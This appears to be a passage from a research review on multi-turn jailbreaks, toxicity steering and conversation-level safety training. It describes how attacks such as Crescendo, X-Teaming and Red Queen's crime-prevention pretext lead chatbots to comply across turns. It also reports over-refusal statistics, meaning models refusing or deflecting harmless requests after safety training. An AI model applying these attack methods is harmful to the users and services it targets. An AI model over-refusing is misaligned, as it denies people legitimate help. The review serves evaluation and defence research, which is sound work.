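Herbster and colleagues measured repetition between turns as the share of sentences that closely matched the meaning of a sentence from an earlier turn, and as the share of four-word sequences that had already appeared. On the second measure, "I am so sorry to hear that" scores 25% if an earlier reply included "I am so sorry about your job", because one of its four sequences is a repeat. Both measures rise in any conversation as the earlier text accumulates, so the researchers compared steered conversations with unsteered ones. In the honesty test, the model with mirror steering repeated itself about as much as an unsteered model with an honest system prompt.

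In the compassion test, repetition within a single reply rose from about 4% to 18% by turn 9 with fixed steering but stayed stable with mirror steering. Mirror steering had a weaker effect on single messages, especially on honesty, so some of its advantage may come from intervening less.

Steering also worked better when it acted on the text the model was reading as well as on its replies. With fixed steering, Llama's single-message honesty score was 75 when every token was steered but only 38 when the reply alone was. This makes sense if the bad prompt influences the reply through stored keys and values. Steering against toxicity may therefore need to act while the model reads a user's insults, but this could make the model worse at recognising that the user is angry.

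### Toxicity in single messages

Herbster and colleagues ran a further test in which the system prompt told the model to be hostile and abusive. They sent 42 messages that invited an aggressive reply, one at a time, and had a language model score the replies from 0 to 100 for non-toxicity.

| Condition | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Good system prompt, no steering | 89.2 | 91.6 |
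| Hostile system prompt, no steering | 19.6 | 20.8 |
| Hostile prompt, fixed steering | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| Hostile prompt, target steering | 83.1 | 92.0 |
| Hostile prompt, mirror steering | 79.0 | 93.3 |

All three methods removed most of the toxicity, but fixed steering seems to have made Llama much less useful. In a separate test of ordinary requests, at the strength used in the table, a judge preferred the steered model's replies to the unsteered model's only 6% of the time. Target and mirror steering stayed close to 50%, the level that indicates no loss. The two tests used different layers, so the 6% may not apply exactly to the model that scored 85.0.

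### What these tests can tell us about detoxification

The three papers give good reason to expect that steering against toxicity would have some effect after ten or twenty turns, but they don't show how large it would be. In the CCS and DIAL tests, steering had to add a subject that the model would otherwise rarely mention, so any fading was easy to see. Steering against toxicity has to make the model leave out toxic language. In a friendly chat, the model would probably stay polite even if the steering had stopped working, so the fading would be visible only once the conversation turned hostile.

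The users in these tests also did not push against the steering. In Herbster and colleagues' conversations, users wanted honesty or sympathy, so their messages pushed the model in the same direction as the vector. A system prompt pushed the other way, but it may have lost influence as the conversation grew. An angry user would push against the steering with every new message.

None of the three papers tested a permanent edit such as GLOSS, which removes toxic directions from the weights, so their results don't show whether such edits last over many turns.

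The missing experiment would measure steering against toxicity in long, hostile conversations:

1. Take a chat model and compare no steering, fixed steering, mirror steering, a polite system prompt, and a polite instruction repeated in every turn. Choose the steering strength on separate conversations.
2. Give the model harmless tasks in friendly, neutral and hostile conversations of the same length.
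3. After 1, 5, 10 and 20 turns, make copies of each conversation and send the same final message, such as "You're useless". Sample several replies, so that differences can't come from the wording of that message.
4. Have people who can see the whole conversation rate the replies for direct and indirect insults. Also measure repetition and whether the model still does the task, because a loop of apologies would get an excellent toxicity score.
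5. In a separate set of conversations, let a user who can see each reply try to provoke an insult.

The researchers would need to report toxicity with and without steering at each point in the conversation. Suppose steering cuts the share of toxic replies from 10% to 2% after one turn and from 40% to 20% after twenty. After twenty turns, it prevents more toxic replies (20 per hundred instead of 8) but a smaller proportion of them (50% instead of 80%). Although steering still reduces toxicity, a user would see toxic replies ten times as often after twenty turns as after one.

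## How much of the gap comes from the conversation, and how much from extra attempts?

A twenty-turn conversation gives a model twenty chances to write a toxic reply, so the total risk grows with length even if the model's protection never weakens. An attacker also learns from each reply, which makes later messages more effective even if the history doesn't affect the model. Published comparisons between single messages and conversations often mix these two effects with the effect of the history. Except where noted, the studies below measured compliance with harmful requests, not toxic language.

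### A steady risk and a rising risk

Suppose each reply in a twenty-turn conversation has a 1% chance of being toxic. The chance that all twenty are non-toxic is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so the chance of at least one toxic reply is 18%. If the protection instead weakens during the conversation, so that the risk rises in equal steps from 0.1% at turn 1 to 2% at turn 20, the chance of at least one toxic reply is 19%.

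| | Steady risk | Rising risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at turn 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Risk at turn 10 | 1% | 1% |
| Risk at turn 20 | 1% | 2% |
| At least one toxic reply in turns 1–10 | 9.6% | 5.4% |
| At least one toxic reply in turns 11–20 | 9.6% | 14.5% |
| At least one toxic reply in all 20 turns | 18% | 19% |

The two models' totals barely differ, although the second model is twenty times as likely to be toxic at turn 20 as at turn 1. Only the turn-by-turn rates show this weakening. Comparing the first model's 1% on single messages with its 18% over a conversation would suggest that it had weakened sharply, even though its rate per turn stayed the same.

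With a less reliable model, the chance of at least one toxic output rises quickly over repeated attempts. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 4.2% of outputs from GPT-2 without detoxification scored above 0.5 for toxicity. At that rate, twenty independent outputs would include at least one toxic one 58% of the time.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, give the general formula:

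S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

S(t) is the chance of getting through t turns without a failure, and h(t) is the risk of a first failure at turn t if there has been none before. Researchers applied these measures to factual answers. After a model answered a question correctly, the user challenged the answer up to eight times, and the researchers recorded when the model first gave a wrong one. If the model never gave a wrong answer, they recorded that it had lasted at least eight rounds, because it might have failed in the ninth.

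The first-failure rate can fall from turn to turn even if no conversation becomes safer, because fragile conversations fail early and drop out of the count. Suppose half of all conversations have a 10% risk of failure at every turn and the other half have none. The average risk is 5% at turn 1. By turn 20, most of the risky conversations have already failed, so the average risk among those remaining is about 1.2%. Li and colleagues found that the risk of a wrong answer was lower in conversations whose messages had already shifted a lot in meaning, and suggested that the models had adapted. The loss of fragile conversations could also have contributed to this pattern.

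Researchers can avoid this problem by continuing each conversation after the first failure and reporting the share of bad replies at each position. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* does this for three open models and two harmful requests. Across the six combinations of model and request, 85–100% of the assistant's first replies were safe, compared with 38–61% of its sixth replies and 15–44% of its 51st (messages 11 and 101, counting the simulated user's messages).

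Extra attempts can't explain this fall, because each percentage covers one reply per conversation. The fall is therefore some of the best evidence that safety really declines, at least for harmful requests. But a model that has started to help may continue for many turns, so the later rates reflect both how often models start helping and how long they continue. The researchers also relied on a single automatic judge, which may have become stricter as the conversation grew more hostile.

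### One attempt against many

*AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attack succeeded 35% of the time with a single message and 86% of the time within five turns, and attributes part of the increase to the model's defences eroding. But if five independent attempts each had a 35% chance, at least one would succeed 88% of the time (1 − 0.65^5), so extra attempts alone could account for the whole gap.

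Real attempts aren't independent, because models refuse some requests almost every time. If 35% of the goals always succeeded and the others never did, five attempts would still give 35%. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a large collection of multi-turn attacks, reports results between that extreme and full independence. In one test, 26.6% of the attacks worked on the first try, 66.5% worked at least once in five tries and 77.9% at least once in ten. Independent tries would have given 79% and 95%. Five fresh attempts with *AutoAdv* would therefore probably have succeeded less than 88% of the time, which leaves room for some effect of the conversation.

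Comparisons between attacks have the same flaw. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a paper in which a new attack succeeded for 89% of goals and an older one for 31%. The new attack was scored on the most harmful of 392 replies per goal, and the older one on a single reply. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

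Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, with a setting that makes replies more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was judged harmful. The best of 17 published attack methods had reached 88% on the same model with a similar number of tries, though a different judge scored the replies. Some of the requests were harmless, including one about using adult dating apps, so 83% overstates the danger. Even so, repeating plain requests, without any conversation, came close to matching a sophisticated attack.

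A single reported success may come after many replies. *TRACE* (2026) notes that two well-known multi-turn attacks run three conversations for each goal, with up to 7 turns per conversation in one attack and 10 in the other. A goal may therefore receive up to 21 or 30 replies. If each reply had a constant 1% risk of failure, 30 replies would produce at least one failure 26% of the time.

*APort Vault* (2026) compares similar numbers of single-turn and multi-turn attacks on AI agents that authorise payments. Attacks using forged receipts succeeded in 112 of 2,183 multi-turn cases and 1 of 2,184 single-turn cases. All other techniques combined succeeded 18 times in about 34,000 multi-turn attacks and 9 times in about 36,000 single-turn ones. Across all techniques, multi-turn attacks succeeded about 14 times as often as single-turn ones, but nearly all of that advantage came from forged receipts.

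The conversation history can still affect the model's answers. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) asked a Llama 3.1 model the same questions after different earlier exchanges. The model tended to repeat its previous behaviour, so a refusal made another refusal more likely. Extra attempts can't explain that result, because the final question was the same.

### How budgets and judges change the ranking of attacks

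In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang and colleagues compared five multi-turn attacks on the same 159 harmful goals. They ran each attack first with its original settings and a limit of 50 exchanges, then with a limit of 10 exchanges, at most three retries per turn, and no fresh starts. They also rescored the results from the original settings, counting a success only if three automatic judges agreed. The next table shows the success rates against GPT-5.

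| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Strict budget, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Strict budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack looked more than three times as effective as Crescendo under the original conditions, but Crescendo did better under strict conditions. Foot-In-The-Door fell from second place to last. Crescendo came first against the other three models, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.

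The strict budget lowered success rates most for attacks that rely on restarting or changing course. Across the four models, ActorBreaker's success rate fell by 20 to 36 percentage points, X-Teaming's by 16 to 31 and Chain of Attack's by 12 to 35. Foot-In-The-Door's fell by at most 7.5 points, and Crescendo's changed by no more than about 5 in either direction.

X-Teaming plans several strategies for each goal. Zhang and colleagues ran Crescendo's single strategy repeatedly, with some randomness in the wording, and it eventually reached a success rate similar to X-Teaming's. Much of the benefit of using many strategies may therefore come from making many attempts.

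The choice of judge had even larger effects on some attacks. Requiring judges to agree cut Foot-In-The-Door's success rate by 59 to 69 points and Chain of Attack's by 42 to 60, but Crescendo's by only 5 to 9. The lower figures may be too low, because a real success is excluded if any judge misses it. If three judges each caught 90% of real successes and erred independently, all three would catch only 73% of them.

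Zhang and colleagues didn't include a single-message condition, so we can't use their results to measure how much a conversation adds to the success rate. Their results do show that two published success rates can differ by 50 percentage points for reasons unrelated to how well the model is protected.

Judges disagree about single replies too. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), two judges scored the same 12 million outputs. One counted 4.4% as successful attacks and the other 0.3%, but only 0.12% were counted by both. For the hardest prompts, false alarms made up about 1.4% of the outputs. If a judge made this error at the same rate on each reply in a conversation, it would wrongly report at least one failure in about 25% of safe twenty-turn conversations.

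### The effective horizon

Even when a conversation does lead a model to fail, most of it may have been unnecessary. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested this by removing the earliest messages from successful attacks. They sent the remaining messages, unchanged, in a new conversation and let the model write new replies. The effective horizon is the smallest number of latest attacker messages that still reaches the same result:

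H = min{k : v_k ≥ v − ε}

Here v is the original attack's score, v_k is the score when only the last k messages are sent, and ε is the largest drop in score the researchers allow. Dividing H by the number of messages in the original attack gives a ratio they can compare across attacks of different lengths.

In one of their examples about toxic language, an attacker began with a neutral question about inequality, moved on to stereotypes and disparaging jokes about poor people, and ended by asking for a fictional character's sarcastic remarks. A judge scored the five replies 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5, with 5 counting as success. The last message sent alone got a reply that scored 4, while the last two together got a 5. The effective horizon was therefore 2, and its ratio to the five messages in the full conversation was 2/5, or 0.4.

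The main experiment used X-Teaming against Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In 111 successful five-turn attacks, the average ratio was 0.51, so about half the attacker's messages were enough on average. For two-turn attacks, the average was 0.73. The ratio for a two-turn attack can only be 0.5 or 1, so about 54% of those attacks must have worked with the last message alone. A different attack on a smaller Llama model gave similar results.

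These findings are evidence against the idea that models fail because of the gradual effect of a whole conversation. They fit with the attacks by Bullwinkel and colleagues that still worked when the entire history was put in one message. But the average five-turn attack needed two or three messages, so the recent history did matter.

The experiment doesn't rule out that the dropped messages helped the attacker. In the example, the replies to the early questions may have helped the attacker find the wording that eventually worked. Someone starting from nothing might still need all five turns, because a replay measures only which messages are needed to make the model fail once the attacker has found them. For the same reason, a limit on conversation length might not stop an attacker who finds the successful messages in one conversation and sends them in another.

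The estimate is also noisy because the model's replies vary. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that repeated replays would make the measure more robust. If the last message usually fails by itself but happens to work in the replay, the measured horizon is 1. A chance refusal makes the horizon look longer than it is. All the attacks were at most five turns long, so the result may not apply to a quarrel that lasts fifty turns.

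The horizon may also be longer for models that are harder to attack. The next table gives the success rates of ordinary five-turn attacks on 159 harmful goals.

| Model | X-Teaming | ActorBreaker |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.9% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 26.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9% | 11.3% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 15.1% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 8.2% |

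The researchers measured the 0.51 on Llama-3.3-70B, the model against which X-Teaming succeeded most often. A more resistant model might take more preparation to break, or its rare failures might depend mostly on luck.

Wei and colleagues also examined TurnGate, a small model that decides at each turn whether to let a conversation continue or block it. TurnGate's developers trained each decision on the rewards from that turn and all later ones, so they trained the first decision in a five-turn conversation on five rewards. Wei and colleagues trained versions that used fewer of the later rewards, or none of them.

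At the original blocking threshold, versions trained on more of the later rewards generally did better. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers chose a suitable threshold for each version. The version trained only on immediate rewards then scored 0.661 and the full version 0.664, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines leaving harmless conversations alone with blocking harmful ones at the right turn. Every version used the whole conversation to decide, so the result applies to how such a policy is trained and doesn't mean that it can ignore the history.

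### MultiBreak's comparison with single messages

*MultiBreak* seems to support the opposite conclusion. It contains 10,389 attacks of two to six turns, covering 2,665 harmful goals. Song and colleagues compared them with single-message attacks on the same goals and found that their advantage grew with the number of turns. In one category of harm, the success rate was 44.8 percentage points higher with six turns than with one.

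The comparison gave each attack one try at test time, but it didn't equalise the effort that went into finding them. For each goal, a model trained to write attacks produced multi-turn versions of three lengths. The researchers tried these on four open models and kept those that succeeded in at least 75% of the combinations of model and judge. Another model rewrote borderline attacks, and the researchers tested them again. Goals still without a successful attack went into the next round. The single-message attacks came from a different tool and didn't go through this selection.

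Even if the number of turns made no difference, a collection of proven attacks would probably succeed more often than an unfiltered one. The 44.8-point increase has another problem, because it comes from the five categories where single messages had done worst. Some of those low rates were probably due to chance, so a second measurement would tend to be higher regardless of how many turns the attacks used.

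Song and colleagues also ran a smaller test that avoids some of these problems. They had their trained attackers write conversations for 50 new harmful goals without further training. The table shows how often each type of attack worked on the first try.

| Model | Original single message | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
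| Qwen-3-8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

The gains over a single message were 3 to 13 points, and the longer conversations were no more effective for Llama. With 50 goals, a rate of 8% is only four successes, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 19%. The single messages were the original requests, while the conversations came from models trained to attack, so skilful wording could explain some of the remaining difference.

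The judges add more uncertainty. In the main test of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 83.3% of the attacks succeeded according to Llama Guard, a safety classifier, but only 26.6% according to GPT-4o-mini. When judges were compared with human ratings for the same model, Llama Guard wrongly flagged 60% of the harmless replies, and a GPT judge matched the human ratings only 13% of the time.

### What a fair test would hold fixed and report

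A test of a detoxification method needs a condition with the same messages and the same number of replies but no conversation history. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025), a study of how chatbots describe themselves in therapy-style interviews, includes such a condition. The researchers asked the same questions in the same order, either in one continuous conversation or in a new conversation for each question.

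For toxicity, researchers could send the same twenty increasingly hostile messages in separate conversations and in one continuous conversation. Suppose a single message draws a toxic reply 1% of the time, at least one of the twenty separate conversations does so 18% of the time, and the continuous conversation does so 30% of the time. Of the 29-point gap between a single message and the continuous conversation, 17 points would come from the extra attempts and 12 from the conversation history.

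The researchers could test which part of the history matters by keeping the last message fixed and varying what comes before it. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) recommends comparing results with the full history, with only the user's messages, and with no history. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes another control, which replaces the model's earlier replies with neutral text of the same length.

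| What comes before the last message | What a comparison with the full history measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The effect of the whole history |
| The user's messages only | The effect of the model's earlier replies |
| The full history, with neutral text in place of the model's replies | The effect of what those replies said, apart from their length |

In this part of the test, the detoxified and original models should receive identical histories so that neither faces a ruder conversation than the other. But identical histories miss one way detoxification could help, because a model that never writes the first insult won't have an insult of its own to build on. The test therefore also needs live conversations in which each model's replies shape what follows.

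If the user in the live conversations is trying to provoke an insult, every model should face the same attacker with the same limits on turns, retries and fresh starts. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) plots the chance of at least one successful attack against the number of attempts, so readers can compare methods at the same number of attempts. The researchers should also publish the toxicity rate at every turn, including turns after the first toxic reply, because a total doesn't show whether the risk rises during the conversation.

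Evaluations should also report results without any provocation, because otherwise a reader might blame the attacks for failures that would have happened anyway. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) lists the share of unsafe replies to plain requests next to the share under attack, and the average gap is 7.57 points. For sexual content, which had the highest share of unsafe replies to plain requests, the attacks produced slightly fewer unsafe replies.

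A judge's errors can look like a difference between models or between turns. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both fail 50% of the time and a judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. The judge still reports failure rates of 46% and 60%, because it misses more failures by one model and raises more false alarms about the other. They recommend publishing a judge's errors separately for each model and attack. A test of long conversations should also report them separately for early and late turns. Owiredu-Ashley's judges all gave the top score to three first-round successes, but agreement on such obvious cases doesn't show that a judge can recognise sarcasm at turn 20.

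Finally, the test has to be large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that small evaluations give wide uncertainty intervals, a particular problem when failures are rare. If 100 conversations contain no toxic reply at turn 20, the true rate could still be about 3%. Researchers would need about 2,300 conversations in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 1% and 2% at that turn. They can't reach that number by counting all twenty replies in each of 115 conversations, because replies in the same conversation aren't independent.

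## Can training on whole conversations close the gap?

Training on conversations makes chatbots much harder to jailbreak with attacks like those in the training data. Protection against other attacks varies, and an attacker who keeps revising failed messages often still succeeds. The attack success rates below measure compliance with harmful requests, so they can't show whether the same training would keep a chatbot polite in a long quarrel.

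### What changes when the training example is a conversation

Training on conversations can use the same loss as ordinary preference tuning, where the prompt x is the conversation so far, including the user's latest message. Developers then have to decide which reply to correct, what to replace it with, and how much an early reply contributed to a failure several turns later.

Suppose a user is annoyed with a colleague called Sam. The user asks for help with an email about a missed deadline, then for a funny description of Sam's work habits, and finally for a nickname based on that description to use in the office chat. The chatbot supplies a cruel nickname. A preference pair for the second request could look like this:

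- **Conversation so far:** the help with the email, followed by the request for a funny description.
- **Rejected reply:** "Sam treats deadlines like rumours."
- **Preferred reply:** "It sounds as if the missed deadline left you with extra work. Shall we put that in the email?"

The rejected reply is mild, but it gives the chatbot material for the nickname. The preferred reply avoids this and helps with the underlying problem. However, many people who ask for a joke about a colleague want only a joke, and a model trained on many such pairs may start deflecting harmless requests.

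The simplest approach is to correct only the harmful reply. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this in *X-Teaming* for XGuard-Train, a collection of 30,000 conversations. They ran their automated attack on 10,000 harmful goals and replaced the harmful replies with refusals. They fine-tuned models to imitate the safe replies in about 14,000 of the conversations, without using rejected replies.

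*Red Queen* (Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) used preference pairs to train models to resist users who conceal harmful intent. In its attack, the user poses as someone trying to prevent a crime. For example, the user claims that a friend is planning something illegal and asks what the plan might look like, supposedly to help the authorities. In each pair, the rejected reply is a harmful plan that a Llama model wrote. The preferred reply is a larger Llama model's refusal, with an explanation of why the act is illegal. The dataset, Red Queen Guard, has 11,200 pairs.

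### Assigning credit to earlier turns

*MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also corrected replies that came before the harm. A search program tries many versions of an attack and calculates, for each attacker message, the share of conversations containing it in which the attack succeeds. If ten conversations contain a message and the attack succeeds in six, the message's risk score is 0.6. When the score exceeds a threshold, the model writes a safer version of its reply to that message, and the two versions become a preference pair. The score measures how promising the attacker's message is, so it doesn't show that the model's reply contributed to the failure.

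In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) test more directly which exchanges an attack needs. They delete one earlier message and its reply, then have the model answer the final request again. If the new answer is safe, they treat the deleted exchange as necessary for the attack. They correct necessary but harmless-looking exchanges differently from openly harmful ones, so the model doesn't learn to refuse both. The preferred reply in a harmless-looking exchange still answers the question but leaves out details that would help with misuse, while in a harmful one it is a refusal or a safe alternative. Their training set has about 2,250 harmless-looking examples and 4,800 harmful ones.

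Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, judge a reply by what happens after it. The model writes two replies, r and r′, at the same point in a conversation. An attacker model continues the conversation from each one, and a reward model scores the two endings for safety and helpfulness. Training minimises

L = [(1/η)(log(π_new(r | s) / π_old(r | s)) − log(π_new(r′ | s) / π_old(r′ | s))) − (R − R′)]²

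Here s is the conversation so far, π_old and π_new are the model before and after the update, and R and R′ are the scores of the two endings. A larger η allows a larger update. (The published formula squares only the difference between the scores, but the paper describes a least-squares problem, which requires the version above.)

Suppose η is 1 and the conversations that follow r and r′ end with scores of 0.9 and 0.3. The loss reaches zero when training multiplies the odds of r over r′ by e^0.6, or about 1.8. Training can therefore make a harmless-looking reply less likely because the conversation after it ends badly. The scores also depend on luck, since a reply followed by a clumsy attack will look safer than it is.

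In the fifth approach, an attacker and a chatbot learn from each other. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker to rewrite harmful requests so that they look innocent, and a chatbot to recognise them. It updates one model while keeping the other fixed, then switches. The chatbot earns rewards for replying safely, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The published procedure uses single rewritten messages, so the results mainly show whether training against a changing single-message attacker also helps in conversations.

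### Success rates before and after training

The next table gives attack success rates for selected models. ActorAttack is an automated attack that approaches a harmful goal through related topics, and MUSE-A is the search-based attack from *MUSE*.

| Training | Model | Attack similar to the training | Multi-turn attack not used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train (Rahman and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | X-Teaming: 80.5% → 22.6% | ActorAttack: 44.0% → 18.9% |
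| Red Queen Guard (Jiang and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-70B | Red Queen: 37.9% → 1.3% | Not tested |
| MUSE-D (Yan and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B | MUSE-A: 36.0% → 1.5% | ActorAttack: 14.0% → 1.0% |
| MUSE-D (Yan and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | MUSE-A: 78.5% → 47.5% | ActorAttack: 57.0% → 14.5% |
| MTSA (Guo and colleagues) | Zephyr-7B | Their own attacker: 74.5% → 23.5% | ActorAttack: 43.5% → 12.5% |
| MAGIC (Wen and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | Disguised single messages: 36.5% → 2.3% | X-Teaming: 94.9% → 85.4% |

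Red Queen Guard has the most impressive result, but its test was also the easiest. Jiang and colleagues tested on attack conversations they had held back from training, but these used the same 40 scenarios as the training set. Most of the harmful acts in the test had probably also appeared in training, in other scenarios. The attacks were also fixed scripts, so the attacker couldn't react to a refusal. A model could pass by learning to distrust anyone who reports that someone else is planning a crime.

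When Jiang and colleagues added 11,500 general safety pairs to the training data for the 70-billion-weight model, attacks succeeded 26.0% of the time instead of 1.3%. They suggest that the two sets of pairs trained the model in conflicting ways. If so, developers can't assume that combining such sets will increase protection.

Guo and colleagues provide better evidence that protection can carry over. Their model wasn't trained on Red Queen conversations, but the attack's success rate still fell from 57.5% to 19.5%. They also compared their method with MART, which trains an attacker and a chatbot in alternation on single messages. Under attack, the MART-trained model failed 48.5% of the time and their own model 23.5%. Training on conversations probably explains part of that difference, though the attacker in this test came from Guo and colleagues' own training process.

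The paper's text gives a failure rate of 22.6% for the model trained on XGuard-Train, but its results table gives 52.2% for the same model. According to a note to the table, the attacker had stronger settings there, with 50 plans for each goal and up to ten turns instead of the usual ten plans and seven turns. These settings seem to have more than doubled the trained model's failure rate. The untrained model's 80.5% has no such note, so comparing it with the 52.2% would understate the benefit of training.

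MUSE-D's correction of earlier turns helped Llama-3-8B very little, but it helped Qwen2.5-7B more. On Llama-3-8B, ordinary preference tuning had already cut the success rate of MUSE-A from 36.0% to 3.5%, and MUSE-D lowered it only to 1.5%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the extra benefit was especially large against ActorAttack, which succeeded 38.5% of the time after ordinary preference tuning and 14.5% after MUSE-D. Yan and colleagues generated the training conversations by attacking Llama-3-8B, so the Qwen model was trained on another model's mistakes.

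### Attackers who adapt and try again

Qibing Ren and colleagues used ActorAttack to make SafeMTData, an earlier and much smaller collection than XGuard-Train. Rahman and colleagues list the success rates of three attacks on Llama-3-8B with and without SafeMTData training.

| Attack | Without the training | With the training |
|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 79.0% | 21.4% |
| Crescendo | 60.0% | 12.0% |
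| X-Teaming | 85.5% | 91.8% |

The training worked against Crescendo, which wasn't the source of the training data, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain X-Teaming's success. X-Teaming tries ten plans for each goal and rewrites a message when the model's replies become less useful to the attacker. If each plan had an independent 22% chance of success, at least one of the ten would succeed about 92% of the time. The training may have made each plan much less likely to succeed without protecting the model from a persistent attacker.

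Wen and colleagues found that X-Teaming succeeded at least once in ten attempts for 94.9% of goals before MAGIC training and 85.4% after. The success rate per attempt fell from 50.7% to 43.0%. Both improvements are small compared with the drop from 36.5% to 2.3% on disguised single messages. Training on single messages therefore transferred only weakly to conversations, even though the attacker in training kept changing its strategy.

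X-Teaming and MUSE-A are harder tests than a fixed script because they can respond to what the chatbot has just written. An attacker could adapt further by training against the finished chatbot. Guo and colleagues trained their final attacker on conversations with the previous version of the chatbot, not the final one. MAGIC's last step does train the attacker against the finished chatbot. Wen and colleagues tested attackers and chatbots from different stages against each other and found that the attacker had increasing difficulty finding new weaknesses. That experiment seems to have used single rewritten messages, so it doesn't show how the chatbot would do against an attacker that had trained against it over several turns.

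### Several methods on the same model

He and colleagues compared three methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using 159 harmful goals. The table gives attack success rates. The last column is for a separate set of disguised harmful requests, each in a single message.

| Training | ActorAttack | MUSE-A | He and colleagues' attack | Single messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 51.6% | 87.8% | 36.4% |
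| SafeMTData | 3.1% | 9.4% | 28.3% | 41.8% |
| MUSE-D | 30.8% | 6.3% | 50.9% | 13.4% |
| He and colleagues, harmful turns only | 17.6% | 1.3% | 10.1% | 8.0% |
| He and colleagues, earlier turns too | 15.7% | 1.9% | 9.4% | 7.7% |

SafeMTData and MUSE-D each worked best against the attack that generated its training conversations. SafeMTData also made the model slightly worse at handling disguised single messages, so a developer who adds conversations to the training data still needs to test the model on single messages.

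He and colleagues argue that correcting the earlier, harmless-looking turns lets the model intervene sooner. But the benefit in this test was tiny. Across the three multi-turn attacks, the percentages correspond to 43 successes out of 477 with those corrections and 46 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the protection came from correcting the harmful replies in the context of the full conversation.

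The MUSE-D results from He and colleagues also differ sharply from those of Yan and colleagues on what appears to be the same Qwen model. Yan and colleagues found that after training, MUSE-A still succeeded 47.5% of the time and ActorAttack 14.5%. In the tests by He and colleagues, the rates were 6.3% and 30.8%, which reverses the order of the two attacks, even though they used the published training data and settings. The two groups used different judges and probably ran the attacks differently. A single before-and-after figure is therefore a poor guide to how much protection a method provides.

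### Over-refusal and loss of ability

Over-refusal, which means refusing or deflecting harmless messages, is a risk when the preferred replies are mostly refusals, because a model can lower its attack success rate by refusing anything that looks suspicious. The next table shows what the five main studies measured. XSTest contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, and harmful ones for contrast.

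| Training | Effect on harmless requests | Effect on general ability |
|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | Combined XSTest error rate rose from 24.0% to 28.0% for Llama and fell from 34.9% to 27.8% for Qwen | Little change for Llama; Qwen's score on school mathematics fell from 0.70 to 0.63 |
| Red Queen Guard | No separate test | Reasoning scores hardly changed; instruction-following rose or fell by up to 2 points |
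| MUSE-D | No separate test in the main results | Mostly small changes; Llama-3-8B's conversation score fell from 7.14 to 6.71 out of 10 |
| MTSA | Conflicting results | Small changes |
| MAGIC | Qwen2.5-7B answered 96.8% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, down from 99.2% | Mostly small changes for the 7B model; the 14B model's win rate in a test of reply quality fell from 38.1% to 31.0% |

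Guo and colleagues' results table for MTSA shows wrongful refusals on XSTest falling from 0.283 to 0.231 for Zephyr-7B and from 0.340 to 0.252 for Llama-2-7B, but their text reports a 5.62% increase in over-refusal. The paper doesn't reconcile the two, so it is unclear whether MTSA made the models refuse more or fewer harmless requests.

Wen and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B only on plain harmful and harmless requests, without an attacker to disguise them. Its compliance with harmless but suspicious-looking requests fell from 99.2% to 49.6%. Full MAGIC training kept compliance at 96.8%, but disguised harmful requests in the same collection succeeded more often, 19.8% of the time compared with 12.7% for the version trained without an attacker. MAGIC reduced compliance with harmless requests more in the larger Qwen2.5-14B, from 100% to 94.4% on this test and from 93.6% to 88.8%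 on XSTest.

The other training data probably affects the size of these drawbacks. *X-Boundary* (2025) describes training with twice as many ordinary examples as multi-turn safety examples. *TRACE* describes the reverse for a rebuilt version of the XGuard model, with 20,000 safety conversations and 10,000 ordinary examples. Neither ratio is necessarily wrong, but changing it may change the balance between refusing attacks and helping ordinary users.

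A more serious gap is that the tests of over-refusal used single messages. Training on attacks such as Crescendo teaches a model to treat a series of harmless questions leading towards a dangerous subject as a warning sign. But a student could innocently ask the same questions about Finland's homemade wartime weapons as the Crescendo attacker did. To measure how much over-refusal this training causes, researchers would need to test the model on harmless conversations that resemble attacks and check whether it still helps at the end.

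### Insults, threats and hate speech

None of these studies reports a separate success rate for insults, threats or hate speech in its main defence results. Guo and colleagues report "toxicity", but they use the word to mean how unsafe a reply is, so polite instructions for a crime would count as toxic.

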